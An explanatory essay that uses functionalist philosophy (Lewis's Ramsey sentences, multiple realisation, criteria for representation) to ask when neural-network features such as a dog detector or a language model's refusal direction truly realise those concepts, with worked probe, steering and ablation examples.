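# Whether neural network features realise high-level concepts such as refusal or dog detection

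## Features, concepts and causal roles

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose settings are learned from examples. Its developers can inspect every number and still not know why it labels a picture "dog" or turns down a request. Researchers try to match parts of the arithmetic with concepts, the high-level categories people use to describe a network. For example, they report a "dog detector" in an image classifier, or a "refusal direction" in a chat model, which is an internal pattern associated with declining to help.

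Such reports include a measurement showing that certain numbers are large on certain inputs, or that changing them changes the output. They also include a claim that this pattern *is* the network's dog detector, or its refusal state. Philosophers of mind have long argued over similar claims about pain and brain activity, and one of their answers, functionalism, carries over to networks fairly directly. A functionalist would describe the causes and effects of a dog detector, then look for whatever in the network fits that description.

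### Activations, neurons and layers

A neural network is made of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. The numbers a layer puts out for a particular input are its activations, and each position in the list is, roughly, a neuron. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay as training set them. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in *d*-dimensional space, which is why researchers describe activations geometrically.

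Most chat models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe this running list, the residual stream, as a shared channel to which every component adds its output. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the numbers at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the rule for layer ℓ is

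h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after the layer and h′_ℓ is the stream once attention has added its share. Since the whole thing is a sum, an investigator can ask how much any one component put in.

Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron's value separately, so each neuron is a distinct unit. Nothing singles out the axes of the residual stream like this, and one could rotate its coordinates without changing the computation. There is therefore no reason to expect a concept that the network represents there to line up with a single coordinate. It may instead lie along a direction that combines several coordinates.

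### What researchers call a feature

The word "feature" has at least four uses in this literature. Early work on image classifiers used it for single neurons, perhaps one for red and another for vertical edges. This was a problem because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts with no obvious connection.

Many researchers then moved from neurons to directions. A direction is a line in activation space, and how far an activation lies along it gives the strength of the feature. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts as such directions. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found representations that no single line captures. According to the related superposition hypothesis, a network encodes far more features than it has dimensions. A space of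 *d* dimensions fits only *d* directions at right angles to one another, so the features would have to overlap, and single neurons would respond to a mix of them. This would explain polysemantic neurons, but superposition too remains a hypothesis for large language models.

Other researchers use "feature" to mean an entry in a large dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explicitly adopts this meaning and treats the relation between these entries and human concepts as an open question. The entries generally differ from individual neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) took a random sample from a dictionary of about a million entries for the model Claude 3 Sonnet and compared each with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of them, even the best-matching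 neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

Finally, a feature can be a node in a circuit, which is a set of connected components that together compute something. Here the focus is on the node's inputs and the components it feeds into.

All of these share a further ambiguity. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means a component of the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and what it represents the content. "The network has a dog feature" could be about either. It is clearer to use "feature" for the vehicle and "concept" for the category people have in mind.

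Definitions of a feature differ in how much they assume. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define it as any subspace of the representation, and use experiments to determine whether the subspace means anything. Under the stricter definition, researchers can't call something a dog feature until they have shown that its activation predicts the concept of a dog and is causally relevant to it. The looser definition suits the question of whether features realise concepts better, because it allows something to be a feature even if it turns out not to represent a concept.

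### A dog direction in two dimensions

Imagine a layer with only two neurons, and suppose that somebody proposes the direction **d** = (0.6, 0.8) as the network's feature for dogs. Its length is 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A picture goes in and produces the activation **h** = (5, 0), so the first neuron is at 5 and the second is silent. To get the reading along **d**, multiply matching entries and add:

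0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3

A direction like this often comes from a probe, which is a small model trained to predict a concept from activations. The researcher collects activations for pictures with and without dogs, labels them, and fits a weight for each neuron. A probe with the weights 0.6 and 0.8 and a cut-off of 2 would classify this picture as containing a dog. The probe uses only an activation's position along one line, so it would give the same result for the activation (3, 1.5), which also has a reading of 3.

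Steering means adding the direction to the activation to see whether a behaviour appears. Adding 2**d** gives (6.2, 1.6), with a reading of 5. If the network now labels a picture of a cat "dog", the direction has some influence on the label.

Ablation means removing the direction to see whether a behaviour disappears. The part of **h** that lies along **d** is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), and subtracting it leaves

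(5, 0) − (1.8, 2.4) = (3.2, −2.4)

The new dog reading is 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92 − 1.92 = 0. But the second neuron's activation has also changed, from 0 to −2.4. If the network also had a grass feature along (1, 0), its reading would have dropped from 5 to 3.2, even though the ablation targeted only the dog feature. Only a feature at right angles to **d** keeps its reading. For example, the reading along (0.8, −0.6) is 4 both before and after. If superposition is right and features overlap, ablating one will usually disturb others a little.

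None of this arithmetic connects (0.6, 0.8) with dogs. An accurate probe shows only that information about dogs can be recovered from the layer. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word or use it.

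Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about refusal. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, then refusal is decodable there, but some earlier state might cause both the activations and the refusal. It is better evidence if changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. That result supports a claim about the effect of the change under the conditions tested, but it does not show that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism. To know what would show that, one needs an account of what a refusal mechanism is.

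### Defining a term by its causes and effects

Functionalism offers the kind of theory needed here. It holds that a state is a pain or a belief because of the part it plays in a larger system, not because of what it consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, and wincing or moaning. On this account, any state with these causes and effects is pain, whatever it is made of.

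In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis works out the logic of such identities using a combination lock on a bicycle chain. By definition, being unlocked is the state that setting the combination typically causes and that typically lets the lock open at a gentle pull. Someone can know this without knowing what is inside the lock. Inside is a row of slotted discs, and setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open. So, for these locks, being unlocked is having the slots in line. The role is the set of typical causes and effects, and its occupant, or realiser, is the alignment of the slots. The identity follows from the definition and the facts about the discs, so nobody has to stipulate it.

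Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, made this into a general method. Take a theory that introduces new terms t₁ … tₙ and write it as one long sentence, T[t₁ … tₙ], in which every other word is already familiar. Replace each new term with a variable and put "there exist" in front:

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T[x₁ … xₙ]

This is the theory's Ramsey sentence, named after Frank Ramsey. It contains none of the new terms, but it still implies everything in the old vocabulary that the theory implied. Whatever makes the sentence true when put in place of the variables is a realisation of the theory.

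Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, illustrates definition by causal role with a detective story. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X later met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The audience understands the story without having heard of X, Y or Z before. If it then learns that Plum, Peacock and Mustard are the only people who did those things, it has learned who X, Y and Z are.

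An example in the 1970 paper is closer to a neural network. Someone explains a machine by listing its states and the rules that determine the next state and output from the current state and input. Later an engineer works out the machinery in full and finds which mechanical states follow those rules. Interpretability researchers are in roughly the engineer's position. They can measure every activation, which neuroscientists can't hope to do with neurons, but they don't have a complete account of the machinery.

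Lewis required only that a state's causes and effects be typical, so a few exceptions don't disqualify it. For everyday psychology, he suggested that a state need only satisfy most of what people commonly believe about it. If a theory contains a small mistake, its terms can still refer to whatever comes closest to making it true, provided that one candidate is clearly closest and is close enough.

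Lewis held that if two different trios fitted the detective's story equally well, "X", "Y" and "Z" would name nobody, much as "the moon of Mars" fails to pick out a moon because Mars has two. Rudolf Carnap had been more lenient and let the terms name the parts of some realisation or other. Barez and colleagues warn that, in a neural network, a direction that can steer the model towards or away from refusal may be only one of several structures that represent refusal. If two patterns in one model filled the role equally well, then on Lewis's view "the refusal direction" would name nothing, even though the model would have refusal states.

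### One role, several realisers

Lewis wrote "for these locks" because being unlocked consists of different things in different kinds of lock. A padlock with a key has no combination discs, and an electronic hotel door may have a motor that draws back a bolt. This is an example of multiple realisation, in which different things fill the same role. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the biological example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees.

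This is compatible with Lewis's demand for a single realiser. He wanted each theory to have one actual realisation, but accepted that it could have had others. He also allowed the occupant of a mental role to vary between species, or even between people, but he ruled out two occupants for the same role in the same case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* distinguishes cases where differently built creatures realize the same state in different ways from more radical cases where a single system does so at different times. Both could happen in networks. Two separately trained classifiers might detect dogs using different patterns, or one classifier might use one pattern for photographs and another for cartoons. A classifier might also use two patterns at once on the same picture. Lewis's worry about the word "the" applies fully only in this last case.

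It takes some care to show that different realisers play the same role. Experimenters once rerouted the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could apparently still see. Sceptics replied that these ferrets saw much less well than normal ones, and that the rerouted cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. So it is doubtful whether the role was quite the same or the realiser all that different. Similarly, one can rotate the coordinates of a network's residual stream without changing the computation, so two patterns can be equivalent even if their numbers are entirely different.

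Functionalists also disagree about what "pain" refers to. Some identify pain with the role, which means being in some state that does what pain does. Others identify it with the occupant, the state that fills the role, which might be one kind of nerve activity in humans and something else in another animal. Similarly, two classifiers that find dogs by different means share a dog detector in the role sense but have different ones in the occupant sense. Experimenters measure occupants, but claims about "refusal in language models" are usually about the role.

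### A dog detector and a refusal state

Here is a short Ramsey sentence for a dog detector:

> There is a state *x* such that pictures of dogs typically cause *x*, whatever the breed, pose or lighting; pictures without dogs typically do not, even if they show a wolf or a lawn; *x* typically raises the network's score for the label "dog"; and without *x* that score typically stays low.

Refusal needs two unknown states, which the sentence defines together:

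> There are states *h* and *r* such that requests for help with something harmful typically cause *h*; *h* typically causes *r*; an instruction to decline, or a lack of the information needed to answer, typically causes *r* without *h*; and *r* typically causes the model to reply that it will not or cannot help, instead of helping.

This role describes general refusal, which is declining for any reason. The role for safety refusal, which is declining because a request is harmful, would omit the clause about instructions and missing information. The two roles might have the same realiser or different ones.

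If the dog sentence were cut down to "dogs cause *x*, and *x* raises the score for 'dog'", many states would satisfy it, because nearly every stage between the picture and the label fits that description. Lewis noticed in 1970 that a stronger theory is less likely to have several realisations but more likely to have none. Philosophers disagree about how much a role should require. The old vocabulary used to define the role must also have a fixed meaning. People mostly agree on which pictures show dogs but agree much less on which requests are harmful, and two laboratories with different lists of harmful requests would be testing for different roles under the same name.

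The two sentences also differ in whether they rely more on a state's causes or on its effects. Lewis remarks in a footnote to the 1972 paper that one could roughly define the sensation of red as the state that the presence of something red is apt to bring about, given open eyes and good light. This defines the sensation by its causes, and a dog detector is mostly defined in the same way. In another footnote he quotes the philosopher D. M. Armstrong, for whom a mental state is primarily one apt to bring about a certain sort of behaviour, and only secondarily, in some cases, one that a certain stimulus brings about. Refusal fits Armstrong's description much better.

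As a result, a dog detector and a refusal state can go wrong in different ways. A dog detector that activates on a photograph of a wolf is in error, whatever label the network then produces, because the photograph doesn't show a dog. There is no comparable fact for a refusal state to get wrong. If a model declines to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, the fault is in *h*, which classed a harmless request as harmful. The state *r* still made the model refuse, which is what makes it a refusal state. Williams and colleagues draw the same kind of distinction between believing that the house is on fire and intending to set it on fire.

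Conversely, a state that tracked harmful requests perfectly but made no difference to the reply would not be a refusal state, even if a probe could read it with complete accuracy. A refusal state is also distinct from the act of declining, since Lewis's account allows a state to occur while something blocks its usual effects. If an experimenter forces a reply to begin with "Certainly, here is how", *r* might remain fully in place even though the model doesn't refuse. A set of well-labelled pictures can therefore be enough to rule out a proposed dog detector, whereas the test of a proposed refusal state is mainly how the model's replies change when someone changes that state.

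## Philosophical arguments about what counts as realising a concept

A Ramsey sentence describes the state an investigator should look for, but someone still has to decide what to put in the sentence and how closely a candidate must match it. Philosophers who write about neural networks have proposed some general standards. Most of these philosophers use the word "represent" and aim to distinguish a pattern of activations that represents dogs from one that merely tends to occur when dogs are present.

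### Harding's three criteria

Something can carry information without having a mind or a purpose. Tree rings, for example, carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out. Information in this sense is never false. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses function to distinguish representing something from carrying information about it. A warm rock and a thermometer both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of representing it, so only the thermometer can be wrong.

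Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns this contrast into three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about that property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding treats these criteria as elements that many philosophical theories share, not as a definition. One of her examples is a language model that wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might explain the mistake by saying that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation works only if some state of the model represents parts of speech and can misrepresent them.

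A probe tests for information. Write *Z* for the property, say whether a picture shows a dog, and **a** for the activations at some layer. The information that **a** carries about *Z* is

I(Z; **a**) = H(Z) − H(Z | **a**)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations, and H(Z | **a**) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss on new pictures can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a good probe sets a minimum for the information. If half the pictures show dogs, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the layer carries at least 0.8 bits about dogs.

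Testing whether the network uses the information is harder. The experimenter has to reduce the information about dogs, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and check whether the network gets worse at its task. But nobody knows how the later layers read the activation. Harding therefore uses probes to represent the ways they might read it, and requires the intervention to make every plausible, successful probe less certain. Suppose a probe gives a picture a 95% chance of showing a dog, which is an uncertainty of about 0.29 bits. An ablation that moves the probe to 50% raises the uncertainty to 1 bit. If another equally accurate probe stays at 95%, the information is still available to the later layers. If the network then continues to label dogs correctly, that is no evidence about whether it uses the information. Harding suggests that plausible probes should be linear and no larger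 than necessary, but she leaves the full list as an open problem.

On her account, an activation misrepresents a property when later layers process it as usual and so treat the input as having a label it lacks. A dog detector that activates on a wolf meets this criterion.

### Freiesleben's two criteria

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, offers a shorter test. A part of a model represents a concept if the part is active on instances of the concept and removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. Freiesleben uses "represents" as physicists do when they say that the variable *m* represents mass in Newton's law, so the test involves no claim about minds. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* uses both criteria as its working standard for sparse autoencoder features.

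Matching units to a concept doesn't show which of them, if any, a network relies on. In ResNet, an image classifier, one matching method linked up to 37 units with "airplane". It counted a unit as a match if the region where the unit was most active and the region that people had labelled overlapped by as little as 4% of their combined area. When researchers removed units, performance on the affected class fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 would probably do little harm, and so that these units don't represent airplanes. The inference is shaky because the remaining units may compensate for those removed, in which case removing all 37 would reduce performance far more than the smaller losses suggest.

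Freiesleben's first criterion suits dogs better than refusal, because an instance of a dog is in the picture before the network processes it, whereas an instance of refusal is something the model does at the end. If "instances" of refusal means harmful requests, the criterion will pick out the harm state *h* from the Ramsey sentence for refusal, not the refusal state *r*. If it means occasions when the model declines, almost any state late in the network will pass, including mere by-products of a decision already made. The case for refusal therefore depends almost entirely on the second criterion, which tests whether the model still declines after the part is removed.

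### What a refusal state could get wrong

Harding's criteria also concern properties of inputs, and it isn't obvious what would count as misrepresentation in the case of refusal. If *r* represented a request as one to decline, and was wrong whenever the request was fine, then a model instructed to decline everything would misrepresent every harmless request, even though it was only following instructions. When a model refuses a harmless request out of excessive caution, the mistake is in *h*.

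One could also treat *r* as a forecast of the model's own reply. The forecast would then be false whenever an experimenter forces the reply to begin with agreement. This is also odd, because a person's plan to catch a train does not become a false belief when someone locks the door.

A better option starts from the difference between beliefs and intentions. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes in a footnote that some states are right when they fit the world, while others succeed when the world comes to fit them. Like a shopping list, a refusal state can go unfulfilled but can't be false. Yetman's account covers only states that are meant to fit the world. Harding's third criterion would apply to refusal if one rewrote it to require that the state can occur without the refusal it normally produces.

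Yetman rejects the third criterion and replaces Harding's list with four conditions that are together sufficient for representation: the state carries information about a feature of the world or the input, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman argues against the idea that correct representation explains success and incorrect representation explains failure. For example, someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, while someone whose map shows only the highways correctly will do fine as long as they stay on the highways.

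These examples show that accuracy alone doesn't explain success, but they do little to weaken Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible. The map with the wrong side streets misrepresents those streets, so it meets the criterion. Yetman's point about tasks is stronger. Harding's criteria apply relative to one task, but a state that represents dogs should help explain what a system does with dogs in general, as a map of Toronto helps with any journey across the city. A direction that accounts only for refusals on one list of harmful prompts would be a poor candidate for *r*, even if it passed every test on that list.

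A direction used for steering can cause refusal without being a refusal state. Adding the harm state *h* would make a model decline more often, by way of *r*. A direction might also do this by scrambling the question until the model replies that it lacks the information to answer, or by acting in the last layer and simply raising the score of the word "Sorry". Joshi and colleagues say that steering identifies a "control handle". To claim that the model has a refusal variable, one needs further evidence that the direction works on new kinds of prompt and affects little else, and, ideally, that interventions on it combine properly with the model's other computations.

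*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between causal relevance and causal role, using an example from songbirds. If experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, its singing breaks down immediately. If they destroy the region permanently, the song worsens for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream, so its effect did not reliably show what the region itself did. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation a component performs, and working out which quantities should change and which should stay the same. For the refusal roles, one would expect adding *h* to make a model both decline a request and call it harmful when asked, and adding *r* to affect only whether it declines.

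A model can also represent refusal without refusing anything. To summarise a news story about a witness who declined to testify, for example, a model needs some representation of declining as a topic. A feature for that topic would be a detector, like the one for dogs, and it could be wrong, for instance by activating on a polite acceptance. A label such as "refusal feature" covers both this detector and the state that makes the model decline, and text in which people refuse things will tend to activate the detector.

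### Thin roles, rich roles and imperfect fits

None of these standards specifies how much detail the role should include. Yetman cites a complaint by the philosopher William Ramsey (not the Ramsey of Ramsey sentences) that, under the usage common in machine learning, practically any causal step between input and output counts as a representation. A role defined that loosely is easy to fill. For example, the complete state of every layer satisfies "Some requests cause *r*, and *r* makes the model decline." Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, warn that if the mapping between a system and its description is too lax, too many claims about representation come out true. In the extreme case, called the triviality problem, almost any system fits almost any description.

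Adding clauses to the definition of a role leaves fewer candidates for realising it. One might require that *r* respond to the same request in any language and however it is worded, not change the model's judgement of harm, and be inactive when the model is only writing about somebody refusing. These are reasonable requirements for a refusal state, but if the best candidate in a network fails even one, nothing in that network realises the role as written. The risk is greater for concepts in the full human sense. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, remarks that a sufficiently rich notion of a concept, such as one that ties concepts to consciousness, rules out networks by fiat.

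How rich the role should be probably depends on what the claim is for. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests needs a state that tracks them reliably, but doesn't need to know what else the state does. Someone who claims that deleting a direction removes the ability to refuse needs the role to include the condition that refusals stop without *r*. A role seems too thin if the same test finds a refusal state in a network that never refuses, and too rich if no candidate passes even in networks that refuse consistently and for what look like the right reasons.

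Lewis allows for near misses, provided one candidate is clearly closest. Some such allowance is unavoidable, because no real classifier responds to all dogs and nothing else, but relaxing the role can also let in competing candidates. The Ramsey sentence for dogs has four clauses: dogs cause *x*, other things don't, *x* raises the score for "dog", and without *x* the score stays low. Suppose meeting any three is enough. A state that responds to wolves as well as dogs then qualifies despite failing the second clause, and a proper dog state with a backup elsewhere in the network qualifies despite failing the fourth. Neither is clearly closest, so by Lewis's rule "the dog detector" names nothing.

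Giving some clauses more weight can break the tie, but the choice of weights then decides the result. A researcher who chooses them after the experiment can justify nearly any preferred candidate by treating the tests it failed as tolerable imperfections. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the weights and the pass mark beforehand.

A second precaution is to check whether a state fits a neighbouring role better and, if it does, to rename the state rather than loosen the standard for the original role. A state that responds to both wolves and dogs is an imperfect dog detector, but it may be a perfect detector of the dog family. A state that accounts for nearly all refusals of harmful requests, but none of the refusals due to missing information, is a bad realiser of general refusal but a good realiser of safety refusal.

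### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues classify evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, with refusal as their running example. Let *y* be 1 when a model refuses and 0 when it complies, and let **a** again be the activations at some layer.

Associations are on the lowest rung. The activations predict refusal if p(*y* | **a**) differs from p(*y*). Interventions are on the middle rung and are written p(*y* | do(**a** := **ã**)), where "do" means that the experimenter sets the activations to **ã** instead of waiting for that value to occur. Counterfactuals about a single case are on the top rung. For example, if a particular prompt got past the model's safeguards and the model complied, one can ask what change in the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt.

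| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
| Intervention | Changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this run, the change would have caused refusal | The same holds for other inputs, unless one has a model of the causal structure |

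A hypothetical example illustrates the difference between the lower two rungs. Suppose a model refuses 30% of a set of prompts, but 90% of those on which a certain direction reads high. An experimenter then sets the direction high on every prompt. If the refusal rate stays at 30%, the direction only correlates with refusal, and some earlier state caused both. If the rate rises to 80%, the direction does influence refusal on these prompts. That result would show that setting the direction high is enough to produce refusal on many of them, but not that the direction is necessary for refusal or the only one that can produce it.

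Harding's criteria fall on different rungs of Pearl's causal ladder. Showing that a state carries information about dogs requires an association, while showing that the model uses that information requires an intervention. A claim of misrepresentation, such as that the model mislabelled a particular wolf *because* its dog state misfired, is a counterfactual claim about one picture.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Unlike most things scientists study, a network can be rerun on an identical prompt with one activation changed, but it is hard to decide what to hold fixed during the rerun. Hu and colleagues cite work in which later components partly compensated for the removal of attention heads, by amounts that varied from input to input. A model that still refuses after an ablation may therefore have been using the removed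 component.

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. The annotators judged this largely by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some writers use loosely, so the figure doesn't mean that half the findings are wrong.

### Whether history matters as well as role

Many philosophers of representation think that what a state represents depends on what the state is for, as well as on its causes and effects, and that what it is for depends on how it came about. Two classifiers could have exactly the same weights even if one was trained on pictures of dogs and the other was produced by a freak accident. Every experiment on their insides would give the same results. A strict functionalist will say that both have a dog detector, while somebody who ties representation to learning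 or selection will say that only the trained one does.

The argument for considering a state's history is that causes alone don't settle what counts as a mistake. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives the example of a vision model that might represent dogs or just fluffy-looking things. If a fluffy cushion sets off the model's state, that is an error if the state represents dogs, but not if it represents fluffy-looking things. Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, tried to solve this with a learning period, during which correction ties the state to dogs. Afterwards, the state can occur without a dog and be wrong. Jerry Fodor objected that a wolf would also have set off the state during the learning period, had one appeared, so the state might as well have meant "dog or wolf" from the start. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* also places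 the problem with Dretske's account in the learning period.

This debate is more tractable for networks than for animals, because training has a definite end and there is often a record of the pictures and labels. If the training set contained wolves labelled "wolf", then training corrected the network whenever it confused wolves with dogs, and Fodor's objection is much weaker. If it contained no wolves, the training history doesn't distinguish "dog" from "dog or wolf". Chat models are harder to assess. As Harding notes, language models are first trained to predict text and then trained further with other objectives, and people use them for tasks that no stage optimised directly. It is unclear which of these stages determines what a state is for.

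Harding avoids the problem by stipulating the task. This seems right for most interpretability work, and it also shows where history enters the functionalist's own account. In the Ramsey sentences, dogs *typically* cause *x* and harmful requests *typically* cause *h*. "Typically" means nothing until someone specifies a range of pictures or requests. The training history and the setting in which people will use the model are both good sources for that range. Two investigators who choose different ranges may disagree about whether a state misfires, even though they agree about every activation.

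### Real parts or useful descriptions

Suppose a direction passes every test for *r*. A realist concludes that the network has a refusal state in the same sense that a lock has slotted discs, while an instrumentalist concludes only that describing the network as having a refusal state predicts its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that such descriptions can be useful without matching the machinery. For example, one can predict what a pocket calculator will display by treating it as representing numbers and adding them, whatever its circuits are doing.

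Yetman gives an argument for taking representations seriously. A squirrel reaches a bird feeder from many starting points and in many conditions. Explaining this in terms of nerves and muscles would require a different account each time, while the squirrel's goal and its sense of the layout explain every case in the same way. This unity is a reason to keep the description in terms of goals and representations, but an instrumentalist would question whether it is also a reason to believe that a separate part of the squirrel does the representing.

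Williams and colleagues object to a different realist assumption, that a network has one true decomposition for the right method to find. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes produce features of different grain. For example, one dictionary might have a single feature for dogs, and another might have several for breeds. Researchers often take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the real features, but biologists describe both a firing neuron and the ion channels inside it without asking which is the true mechanism. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This doesn't imply that features are fictions, since neurons and ion channels both exist.

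The comparison works for descriptions at different levels, but less well when two descriptions compete at the same level. Joshi and colleagues point out that if a set of internal variables only has to reproduce the activations, any reversible remixing of them does equally well. For example, one solution might have separate variables for speech and music, while an equally good one might blend speech and music in both variables. The only reason to believe in the separate variables would then be that they are easier to read.

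Some researchers reply that whether features are real doesn't matter, as long as they are useful on test tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is a reason to expect success elsewhere only if it rules out other internal explanations under which the features would pass the test but fail elsewhere. This seems correct, and it narrows the dispute considerably. Anyone who wants to know whether a refusal direction will still work on next year's prompts has to consider what is happening inside the network, whether or not they call the feature "real". The Ramsey sentence is realist in a minimal way, since it begins "there is a state", but it doesn't specify how large the state is or whether anyone would see it as a natural unit.

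### Acting on a concept without a feature for it

A network may have no internal state that realises a concept such as refusal. In *Styles of Mental Representation*, Dennett argued against the assumption that a system can act on a piece of knowledge only if some part of it explicitly represents that knowledge. He used the term "tacit" for knowledge that shows up only in a system's dispositions.

A system can act in line with a reason, goal or rule without representing it. AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, may choose one chess move over another because a long search showed that it led to better positions. It "knows" that the move is better in the sense that it reliably plays it, but no activation need represent the reason. Similarly, bacteria behave in ways that promote their survival and reproduction without representing either goal.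 Requiring a representation in every case also leads to a regress. If a system can follow the rule for how knights move only by consulting an internal statement of it, something has to follow that statement too, so at some point there must be machinery that behaves correctly without consulting one.

A network might refuse in the same way. One component could make an apology slightly more likely after words about weapons, another could make "Sure" slightly less likely after a question about poisons, and a few hundred more could have similarly small effects. The model would decline harmful requests quite consistently, but a search for *h* would find nothing compact. A complete catalogue of the model's features could then omit something the model reliably does, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to establish a model's safety by checking such a catalogue.

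A functionalist can reply that all those components together have the right causes and effects, so together they are the realiser. But this comes close to the very thin role on which a layer's complete state counts as a refusal state. The disagreement is about how compact a realiser must be, and defining the role doesn't settle that. Settling it requires a further condition, for example that *h* occupies a few dimensions, or that one can change *h* without affecting other things.

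The tacit view is also less plausible for some states than for others. A model that starts its reply with "I can't help with that" has settled on declining by then, and something inside it must cause that opening rather than a helpful one. This is some reason to expect a fairly explicit state for the decision, as there is for AlphaZero's chosen move, but much less reason to expect one for the grounds of the decision. *r* may well be explicit in a network where *h* is tacit, and a dog classifier could have an explicit state for its verdict but only many small tendencies behind it. Finding a feature refutes the tacit view for that concept in that network, but failing to find one is only weak evidence for it, because researchers may have searched for the wrong kind of structure.

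### Concepts that only partly fit

The remaining worry is that people sort the world into the wrong categories for describing a network. People distinguish dogs from wolves and harmful from harmless, but a network trained to predict well may sort things differently. Freiesleben gives the example of sweaters, whose texture is a good cue that people hardly use. In other work, one classifier learned to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, and another labelled a panda a gibbon when the image contained a little added noise that people couldn't see. Freiesleben concludes that networks learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, and speculates that there are many more useful concepts of the non-human kind.

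Boge calls what networks have instead "functional concept proxies". A proxy for something fills the same causal roles as that thing within a certain set of contexts, but fails to in some context outside it. For example, a colleague with someone's vote can stand in for them at a meeting but not at home. The concept of a dog leads a person to remark on a cute dog when one is in view, and to infer that shouting "sit" might have some effect. A network's proxy for that concept fills the same roles within a set of tasks *T* but fails on other tasks. For instance, the proxy might not be connected with legs, fur and ears, so it would fail on a task that requires those connections.

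The definition is permissive. Boge grants that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for *person*, though only because its designers put it there. If *T* is small enough, almost anything is a proxy for almost any concept, so such a claim is worth little without a description of *T*. The objection about missing connections also applies less well to current chat models than to a classifier that only outputs labels. Chat models recognise dogs in pictures, describe their anatomy and give advice on training them, and Boge expected that systems with several kinds of input would make it easier to argue that networks have real concepts.

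Lewis's imperfect realisers meet most of the clauses, whereas proxies meet all of them but only on some kinds of input. A state that responds to wolves as well as dogs in every sort of picture is an imperfect dog detector. A state that detects dogs perfectly in photographs but not at all in cartoons is a proxy relative to photographs, and anyone who knows this can rely on it there. Similarly, a state that tracks alarming vocabulary might match people's judgements about harmful requests on every prompt in a test set, but outside it class a question about killing a frozen program as harmful, or miss a dangerous request in bland language.

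Boge is more troubled by the opposite case, where the network's category is the better one. A network that predicts protein shapes may succeed because it responds to regularities for which biologists have no concept. Lewis's method is of little help here because it defines new terms by their links to words people already understand, and such a feature may have causes that nobody can yet describe. Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers may sometimes have to coin new words for what they find. That would mean starting from the feature and working out its causal role, instead of starting from a role and looking for whatever fills it.

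## Mathematical results on when a network implements a concept

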